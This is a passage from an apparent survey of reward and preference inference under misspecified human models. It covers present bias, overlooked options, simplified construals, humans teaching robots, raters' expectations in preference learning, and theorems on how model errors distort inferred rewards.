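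In another experiment, the participants knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation for each path matched the participants'. Both ranked simple preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that the near branch was open, above temptation. The model ranked temptation lower because temptation explains these paths only if the café's value falls in a narrow range.

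Fifty people also judged the three episodes together, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. That is close to the model's 59%, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

Human judges may be a reasonable standard here, because people seem to notice present bias in others more than in themselves. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, estimated how much weight people doing a tedious task gave to later outcomes relative to immediate ones, where 1 means no bias. The estimate was 0.82. Participants put other people's weight at 0.87 and their own at 1.03.

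*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks and found that they understood at most 24% of their own bias. A learner that has to model everybody as the same type should therefore probably assume they are naive about their bias.

The bias can be large outside the laboratory. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) combined a field experiment on about 2,000 American adults with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. A recommender that counted all of that time as a sign of what users value would be badly wrong, although Allcott and colleagues point out that people can overuse something and still gain a lot from it.

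Participants also showed some of Beth's foresight. When the researchers offered a tool for setting daily limits, 89% used it, and average use fell by 16%. The researchers had helped them set it up, so fewer people would probably use the tool unprompted.

### Why the right model of planning may not be enough

A learner may be unable to infer what someone wants even with an exact model of how they plan. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym, where joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is therefore worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, but once the person has joined, exercising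 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, so they join and then go home, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never joins.

Suppose instead that joining is worth 1, exercising −1 and the benefits nothing. A naive person with these rewards behaves identically, noise included, because joining still looks worth 1 and exercising −1. This person likes having a membership and dislikes exercise, so a helpful machine should let them go home. The other person would gain 13, without discounting, from joining and exercising, and might want a push to do so.

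Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function in almost any environment where episodes end. The exception is when the machine discounts the first step exactly as the person does. The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so observing the person in a different one can help. For example, only the person who likes having a membership would be inclined to join a gym they knew was closed. Evans and colleagues' three lunches help in a similar way, because their model assumes that each restaurant's value stays the same from one lunch to the next.

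### Options the demonstrator never considered

A demonstrator can also fail to consider some policies at all. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

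A person's choice set is the set of options they choose from. A learner watching a demonstration has to guess this set. The relevant belief is the person's belief about which policies they could follow.

Suppose the owner in the cup example carries the cup and wrongly thinks the hallway is blocked, so they consider only crossing the rug, worth 6, and giving up and walking to the charger, worth 0. The learner models the choice as one between the hallway and the rug. It starts with equal probability on the true values (hallway 9, rug 6) and the swapped values (hallway 6, rug 9). With β = 0.2, one trip over the rug raises the probability of the swapped values to 65%, and five in a row raise it to 95%.

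With the correct choice set, the same five trips would raise the probability of the swapped values only to 63%. The trips are still slight evidence for those values, because an owner who valued the rug more would choose it over the charger more reliably. If the owner ever did give up, the learner would observe a choice its model had ruled out. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe policy.

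They divide the undetected errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter compares the person's true set of options with the set that the learner's model assumed. A means that the best option in either set was in both, and B means that it was only in the assumed set. The number describes how the assumed set relates to the true one.

The experiments measured the harm by simulating people walking through four grids containing patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their choice set, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and each extra step. Regret is the return lost by using the assumed set instead of the true one, and it is negative when the error happens to help.

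| Class | Assumed choice set | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

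Median regret was zero in every class, so the robot often ended up with an equally good policy despite the error. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret. Each class had 24 trials, and a single B3 trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of that average.

In one B3 case, the person disliked both lava and long walks but had only two paths to choose from, both poor, and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's model was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

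Such a complete reversal can happen only if the demonstration is the worst option in the assumed set. This cannot happen in the A classes, where the person demonstrates the best option. In B2, the assumed set contains every option the person considered, so if they considered more than one, it includes something worse than their choice.

The near-zero results for the A classes come partly from the experimental design. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from the true set of options as from the assumed one, and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. A designer who habitually imagines too few options would have no opposite errors to cancel the losses.

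Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal because the word "goal" suggests that a path should end there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and instead demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot's regret was 0.666.

They suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice fails for the peanut shopper, who noticed only one packet. Assuming a larger set adds only better-value packets that the shopper never saw, so the purchase looks even more like a preference for bad value.

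### Inferring preferences when the choice set is unknown

These experiments show how much it would help to know the true choice set, but not how to find it. Economists have shown that it cannot be inferred from choices alone. As *A Random Attention Model* (2017) points out, any choice can be explained by assuming the person noticed only that option, in which case the choice tells us nothing about their preferences.

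A learner could assume only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. Suppose the cup's owner considers at least two of the three routes and always takes the best one they consider. If they take the route over the rug, the learner can infer only that it is not the worst of the three. This assumption keeps the learner from reaching the wrong conclusion about the hallway, but isn't enough to lead it to the right one.

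*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of assumption to households choosing the excess on their car insurance. The model could explain the households' choices only if more than three in four of them had not considered every available option. Once the model allowed for this, low levels of risk aversion could explain the data, whereas some earlier studies had inferred levels that seemed implausibly high. Modelling the choice set therefore greatly changed the inferred preferences, though it gave a range of possible values rather than a single estimate.

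### Planning with a simplified picture of the task

Research on attention explains more specifically which options people miss. A construal is the simplified picture of a task that someone plans with. For instance, a driver who wants to overtake may keep track of the car ahead and the one in the next lane but ignore a parked car. According to *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), people choose a construal by weighing how well the resulting plan would work in the real task against how many details they must keep in mind.

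Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve mazes and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted their answers. In a harder test, where some important obstacles lay far from the best path, it also predicted which obstacles people remembered. It explained those results better than any of ten alternatives, including several based on how people search for a route.

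A construal affects what people believe their own policies would lead to. Someone who has not noticed a door thinks walking in its direction would not lead anywhere. This differs from misunderstanding the physics of a task, such as how a vehicle responds to its controls, but the effect on a learner can be similar.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested the consequences in grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks. Some blocks have pale notches that a walker can pass through, but a simulated walker who overlooks the notches treats the whole block as a wall. In one scenario, this walker prefers pink but goes there in only one of three grids. They go to yellow in the other two, where every route to pink passes through a notch.

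Rane and colleagues compared a standard learner, which assumed that the walker knew about the notches, with one that inferred the walker's rewards and construal together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\xi)\propto P(\xi\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Here ξ is the observed path and T̃ is the task as the walker pictures it. The standard learner confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the walker understood the notches, the joint learner did as well as the standard one.

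A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose walkers go to their preferred goal 90% of the time when they think they can reach both, and otherwise go to the only one they think they can reach. The probability of one trip to pink and two to yellow, in the grids described, is then:

| | Knows about notches | Overlooks notches |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
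| Prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner that considers only the first column gives yellow a probability of 90%. One that starts with equal probabilities for all four cases gives pink a probability of 83%. Without the grid where pink is plainly within reach, this learner would give pink only 36%.

Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised it could use the notches. In the hard scenario, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and at 0.757 with the standard learner's.

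Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so the 70% is the more informative result. But the instructions warned participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when prompted, but not how often they do so unprompted.

Modelling the construal corrected the inference here, but the learner had been told that notches were the one thing a walker might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless such features. Construals can also change as people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who are still learning to act well. They prove that a system inferring these demonstrators' preferences can have guarantees in some cases but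 not in others.

A wrong assumption about attention does sometimes leave visible traces. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. They then tried to explain the driving by adding a reward for crossing ice between traffic cones, and also let the learner adjust the driver's noise and discounting. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the best-fitting imitation mostly crossed only one and sometimes failed to reach its destination.

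Banerjee and colleagues also did the reverse, assuming they knew the driver's rewards and inferring what the driver tended to ignore. They estimated the tendencies to overlook ice and cones well, but parked cars were harder, because hitting one is penalized so heavily in their simulation that drivers usually pay attention to them whatever their habits. The method also worked in simulated traffic based on real road scenes, with about twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver. They have not yet tried it on human drivers, or inferred rewards and attention together.

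## Beliefs about how the AI will learn and act

People behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. The owner of the cup robot might take a conspicuous detour around the rug to show that it matters. A rater who watches a clip that stops halfway has to guess what the robot would do next. Both people act on a prediction about the machine, and a learner that is wrong about that prediction will misinterpret what they do.

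### Teaching a robot

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. A **literal** human just does the task well, as standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes. A **pedagogic** human also considers what the robot will learn from each action, because a better-informed robot is more helpful.

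This leads to a regress. The robot has a belief about the human's goal. To choose an informative action, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief. To interpret that action, the robot needs a belief about the human's belief about its own belief, and so on. Fisac and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the human knows the robot's current belief, b_R. The human chooses by the Boltzmann formula and the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

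$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b_R,a_R;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b_R,a_H,a_R;\theta)},\qquad b_R'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,b_R,a_R;\theta)\,b_R(\theta)$$

Here θ is the human's goal, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and Q is the pair's expected return, which depends on what the robot will believe next. This makes the formulas circular, since the human's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on how the human chooses. A solution is a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent. Fisac and colleagues find it by working backwards from the end of the task.

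In their example, a human wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Only salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human waits, and a robot that expects the human to teach concludes that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A robot that assumes the human is literal sees the same actions but never works out the recipe.

With four recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic human and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. At β = 1 the figures were 29% and 24%, because the human's choices were so noisy that they conveyed little under either method. The humans were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

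There can also be several fixed points. A human might press a red button to ask for a red object, but pressing the blue one would work just as well if both players expected it. So two players who both reason about teaching could still misunderstand each other if they followed different conventions.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching (pedagogic) or not (literal). They call the robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

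In one example, a robot watches someone walk and must infer whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal therefore treats a walk on the pavement as weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that assumes the human is pedagogic treats it as proof.

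Suppose the robot knows that grass is allowed in 70% of gardens, a figure chosen here for illustration. After seeing a walk on the pavement, the literal robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 54%, so that is its guess. The pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden. Their guesses are correct this often:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 100% | 65% |
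| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in any game where the human and robot share a payoff U. With H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones,

$$U(R_1,H_0)\le U(R_0,H_0)\le U(R_0,H_1)\le U(R_1,H_1)$$

The first inequality holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀, the second because H₁ by definition does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the third because R₁ is the best response to H₁. So treating a literal human as pedagogic never gives a better result than treating a pedagogic human as literal.

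The theorem ranks how well each pairing does, not how much each mistake lowers the score. In the garden, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human scores 30 points lower than a pedagogic robot would, while a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human scores only 5 points lower than a literal robot would. The literal robot has the better worst case, but the pedagogic robot is right more often on average if more than one person in seven is pedagogic.

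Milli and Dragan's results with real people favour the literal robot more clearly. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the walker two points. Some participants, the literal group, were scored only on their own walk. The teaching group knew that another person would learn from their walk and earn them a bonus, and they tended to visit more of the safe colours. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the teaching group, but this difference was not significant.

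One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model did not improve its inferences, although the mixed model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictive model can even make inferences worse. In their example, three people have one goal and six have another, and both groups choose an ambiguous action a third of the time. Under a model with these correct frequencies, the action provides no evidence about a person's goal. A model that exaggerates how often the larger group chooses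 the action assigns that group's goal a higher probability, and that goal is the right one two times out of three. The second model predicts the actions only a quarter as well, but it assigns the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model.

This happens because both models start by assuming the goals are equally common. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would do better. One mistake about people was compensating for another, so correcting only one made the results worse.

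### When the literal robot cannot be corrected

Someone who wants the robot to stay off the grass has no way of convincing the literal robot in the garden example. Keeping to the pavement raises its probability for "forbidden" from 30% to 46%, and no other walk would raise it further. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this an inference ceiling. Suppose an action is the only good one under the true goal, but one of m equally good ones under the alternative. If the robot initially gives the true goal a probability of b, a perfectly rational literal human's action raises it to

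$$\frac{mb}{mb+(1-b)}$$

With m = 2, this stays below one half whenever b is below one third. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task, a literal robot that starts with b below one third builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. A pedagogic robot would treat the same action as a signal of the human's goal, because a human with the other goal would have chosen the alternative action.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes pedagogic robots easier to control even when their model of the human is inaccurate. That is a good reason to use one where people can watch the robot respond and learn to steer it, but a weaker reason when the robot learns from a single demonstration, because a literal human who happened to take the pavement would get no chance to correct the robot's mistake.

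### Guessing what the robot believes

A real teacher does not know the robot's belief and has to infer it from what the robot does. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give their simulated human a particle filter for this purpose. The human keeps 100 guesses, or particles, each of which is a full set of probabilities that the robot might give to the possible goals. After each turn, the method

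1. updates every guess in the way the robot would update its belief after the latest actions;
2. gives more weight to guesses under which the robot's observed action was likely;
3. draws a new set of 100, so that guesses with high weights multiply and the others tend to disappear.

The human then uses this estimate in place of b_R in the Boltzmann formula, but the robot still interprets the human's actions as if the human knew the robot's belief exactly. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that the estimate and the robot's actual belief eventually coincide, though the robot's model of the human is wrong until they do.

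Li and colleagues compared the method with three others in simulated kitchens and grids. It gave the robot the most confidence in the human's true goal, and it earned the highest reward in the two largest kitchens, which had eight and ten recipes. The simulated humans chose their actions differently depending on the method, so part of this advantage may come from better teaching.

Another test varied β, which sets how rational the human is. At β = 0.5, the human's estimate never converged to the robot's actual belief. At 1, 5 and 10, it converged after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. But the robot ended up less sure of the true goal at β = 10 than at β = 5, so a person can apparently know what the robot believes and still fail to teach it what they want. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people choose fewer instructive actions.

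### Comparing clips that stop halfway

Raters of short clips face a different prediction problem. The standard formula scores a clip by its **partial return**, which counts only the rewards in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the **bootstrapped return**, which adds what the rater expects to happen next:

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t),\qquad \text{bootstrapped return}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t)+V(s_T)$$

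V(s_T) is the return the rater expects from the clip's last state onwards. It depends on how they think the world works and on which policy they think the agent will follow.

Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose a rater compares two clips that stop just after the car has chosen a road. Each unit of time subtracts 1 from the reward, arriving adds 20, and each clip lasts one unit. The cliff road needs three more units and the inland road eight. If the car falls off the cliff, the rest of the trip is worth −100. These numbers are illustrative.

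| | Cliff road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 |
| Expected continuation if the car drives perfectly | 20 − 3 = 17 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Expected continuation if it falls 10% of the time | 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 100 = 5.3 | 12 |

With β = 0.2, a rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff clip 73% of the time, compared with 21% for a rater who expects clumsy driving. If training follows the optimistic rater and sends a clumsy car along the cliff, the average loss is 6.7. The inland road is better whenever the chance of a fall exceeds about 4.3%.

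The regret model, introduced in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), is an alternative to the standard formula that builds in this optimism. It assumes that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that when two clips start in the same state, the value of that state cancels. In a deterministic world, the rater is then comparing the clips' bootstrapped returns, meaning each clip's partial return plus the value of acting optimally from where it ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that regret describes real preferences better than partial return does. Regret can explain why people prefer one of two clips with the same partial return.

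Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with whatever policy the rater has in mind, π_b:

$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{h'}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

Here h and h′ are the two clips. The advantage A^{π_b}(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow π_b than to follow π_b from the start.

### What raters should expect of the agent

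Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's belief as ideal if, for a fixed set of clips, it produces answers that would lead to the best policy training can reach. Raters should assume optimal behaviour if their answers are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy. If the agent is limited, they should instead assume the best policy it can achieve.

Their main theorem limits the harm from a wrong belief. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, answers without noise, and compares single steps, and suppose that training produces a policy that respects every answer. The average return then falls by at most

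$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This is because the mistake can change the agent's choice only in that state, and the agent loses at most δ on each visit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) covers the worst case, in which the agent is always in that state. An extension of the theorem replaces this factor with the expected number of discounted visits. The car chooses a road only once, so its loss is at most δ. The optimistic rater values the cliff choice at 16 when it is worth 4.3, an error of 11.7. The actual loss is 6.7, which is within that limit.

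They then tested limited agents in a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agents moved at random some of the time, and simulated raters assumed the right or wrong amount of randomness. The average returns after training were:

| Randomness the rater assumes | Agent 0% random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
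| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the highest average for every agent except the one with 10% randomness, where assuming perfection worked better. At 30% randomness, the accurate belief's lead over assuming perfection was small, and the error margins overlapped. Underestimating the perfect agent lost up to 6.2 points, while assuming the clumsiest agent was perfect lost 1.1. Telling raters to be cautious about every agent would therefore be a poor rule.

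To find out whether real raters' answers depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138 after applying attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no such video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, for example overtaking a slow vehicle or staying behind it.

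People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The crash video might also have made people warier of driving in general. But participants who had seen it wrote more critically about the car's own skills when asked what it should learn.

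Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical behaviour from the current policy, and repeating this as training proceeds. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate answers by hiding the agent's failures. They have not yet shown that the method improves an agent trained on real people's answers.

### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy instead use a method that does not require the rater's expectations to be accurate. Their learner fits a reward R and a continuation value V to the rater's answers, and keeps only R. Comparisons between two clips that end in the same state help separate R from V, because V is the same for both clips and cancels.

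A learner that assumes partial return can account for the optimistic rater's 73% preference only by making the start of the cliff road worth 5 more than the start of the inland road. A learner that also fits V can attribute the 5 points to what the rater expected to happen next. With enough other clips, including some that show falls, this learner can recover the true rewards. If it also uses the car's actual 10% chance of falling, it will choose the inland road, even though the rater preferred the cliff road.

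*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that when raters compare single steps from the same state, a learner that assumes they are comparing partial returns learns the value function V as the reward, up to a constant. In its example, an agent must pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. Raters value the intermediate state for what comes next, so the trained agent stays in it forever, which is the worst possible policy.

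Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which fitting both functions works. Under these conditions, if R and V together fit all of a person's preferences between clips, R ranks possible futures as the person does. Some reward function must describe the person's preferences over futures. The person must judge each clip as if some fixed policy and some fixed model of the world would generate the rest, though neither has to be correct. The person must also believe that nothing in a clip permanently affects the long run, so the theorem does not cover a rater who thinks that one mistake could leave the world worse off forever.

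In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Their answers differed, yet the learner recovered the same reward from both. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower with larger values of V and faster when clips ended in the same state.

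Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which combinations of rater and learner lead to the right reward with unlimited data. Cumulative advantage is the regret model with the sign reversed.

| What the rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater understands the environment | Only if the rater understands the environment | Only if the rater understands the environment |
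| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero. But it cannot correct for the errors of a rater who judges by regret and misunderstands the environment.

It also requires a learner that fits a reward. Dandekar and colleagues' grid agents learned a policy directly from the comparisons, so they had no separate reward to keep when the raters' expectations were wrong. The accuracy of those expectations matters more for such methods. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, raters see everything that happens in each clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining it with Lang and colleagues' model for raters who have to guess both what the agent has done and what it will do next.

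## How errors in a model of human behaviour carry over to inferred rewards

Marklund and Van Roy's learner can cope with a rater's false expectations because its model includes them. Most learners' models omit something, such as a false belief, a bias or an option the person never noticed. Several researchers have studied how such omissions affect inferred rewards in general, mostly when the learner infers them from demonstrations, and their theorems seem at first to conflict.

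### Where a learner with the wrong model ends up

A learner usually chooses the rewards that make the observed behaviour most probable, or updates on the behaviour with Bayes' rule. If its human model is wrong, both methods converge on the rewards whose predicted behaviour is closest to the real behaviour in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over actions, this is

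$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and large when q gives a low probability to something common under p. If a person takes the hallway 65% of the time, the divergence is about 0.05 when a model predicts 50% and 2.3 when it predicts 1%.

Let π* be the person's real policy, π̃(·; θ) the policy that the model predicts for rewards θ, and w the frequency of each state in the data. With unlimited data, the learner infers

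$$\tilde\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{s\sim w}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

This is because the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions equals a constant minus this divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the Bayesian version, in which the posterior concentrates near the possibilities in the prior that are closest to the truth in KL divergence.

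Suppose the cup robot's owner demonstrates the task every day, and the hallway is worth 3 more than the rug. On 70% of days they know the hallway is clear, and they take it on 65% of those days. On the other 30% they wrongly think it is blocked and cross the rug, so they take the hallway on 45% of all days. A learner that assumes they always know the hallway is clear, with β = 0.2, infers that the rug is worth about 1 more than the hallway. If the owner made the mistake on only 10% of days, it would infer that the hallway is worth 1.6 more. The inferred reward changes with how often the owner is mistaken, even though what they value stays the same.

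More data makes the learner more confident in its wrong answer. After 10,000 days, its 95% interval for the hallway's advantage runs from about −1.2 to −0.8, while the true value is 3. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that even when the best-fitting value is right, the share of such 95% intervals that contain it can be very far from 95%.

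The frequencies w also affect the result, because a model that cannot fit every situation fits the common ones best. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes this effect in direct preference optimisation. The method can only represent rewards that match some policy of the language model. If the true rewards are not among them, it finds the closest match, measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair of answers by how often raters compared it. Changing those counts can change the result, and the trained model can end up with a reversed preference or a lower average reward than it started with. The raters in this analysis behave exactly as assumed, so the error comes entirely from the limited set of policies.

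### Good predictions and wrong values

In the hallway example, the learner predicts the owner's routes perfectly. It expects the owner to take the hallway on 45% of days, and the owner does, so no one could detect the learner's mistake from the daily record of routes.

A maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational one, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward function for which the model predicts exactly that policy. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the inferred rewards are the person's real ones.

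Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a learner that is confident even though its model fits poorly. A person has nine days to write a paper, which is tedious but matters to them, and they put it off until the last day. One learner assumes the person is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, this learner is very confident that the person doesn't care about the paper, because an optimal person who cared would have started at once. When the person writes it, the learner infers that their choices are very noisy, and its estimate of how much they care returns roughly to where it began. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

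Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* compares the general problem to fitting a straight line to a curve. The line can fit well where there is data, but its slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from. He suggests judging an inferred value by whether it predicts well in many situations, including ones that have not occurred. This test would expose the hallway error. If someone told the owner each morning that the hallway was clear, the owner would take it 65% of the time, but the learner would still predict 45%.

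The test also has limits. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A model that assumes he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a wide range of situations, but he may not value it at all. If so, his belief about his own future policy helps keep him smoking, and data about his smoking alone might never be enough to distinguish that belief from a taste for cigarettes.

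### A tiny difference in behaviour and a large error

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether rewards inferred using a nearly correct model are themselves nearly correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

The discouraging one is their Theorem 2. It applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Take any human model, any set of demonstrations and any ε above zero. Then there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by a KL divergence of less than ε in every state and for every reward function, but for whom

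$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2>\tfrac12\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

Here θ* is the person's true rewards, and the right-hand side is half the largest possible squared error. Each demonstrated action is the one the person is most likely to take, so the demonstrations aren't flukes in the obvious sense.

In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They like high numbers if a parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The learner assumes they are Boltzmann-rational. But when θ is near 0, they also have a fixation on numbers extremely close to 1, which they are a billion times more likely to pick than the model predicts. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0.

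The fixation barely changes the person's overall behaviour because it covers such a narrow range. If they fixate only on numbers within half a trillionth of 1, they pick one about three times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is about 0.006. The example works only because the data consists of that rare choice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem relies on a person whose quirks coincide exactly with the actions in the data, and consider this unlikely in practice.

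### When small errors stay small

Their encouraging result, Theorem 3, limits the average error over the datasets that a person might produce:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb E_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

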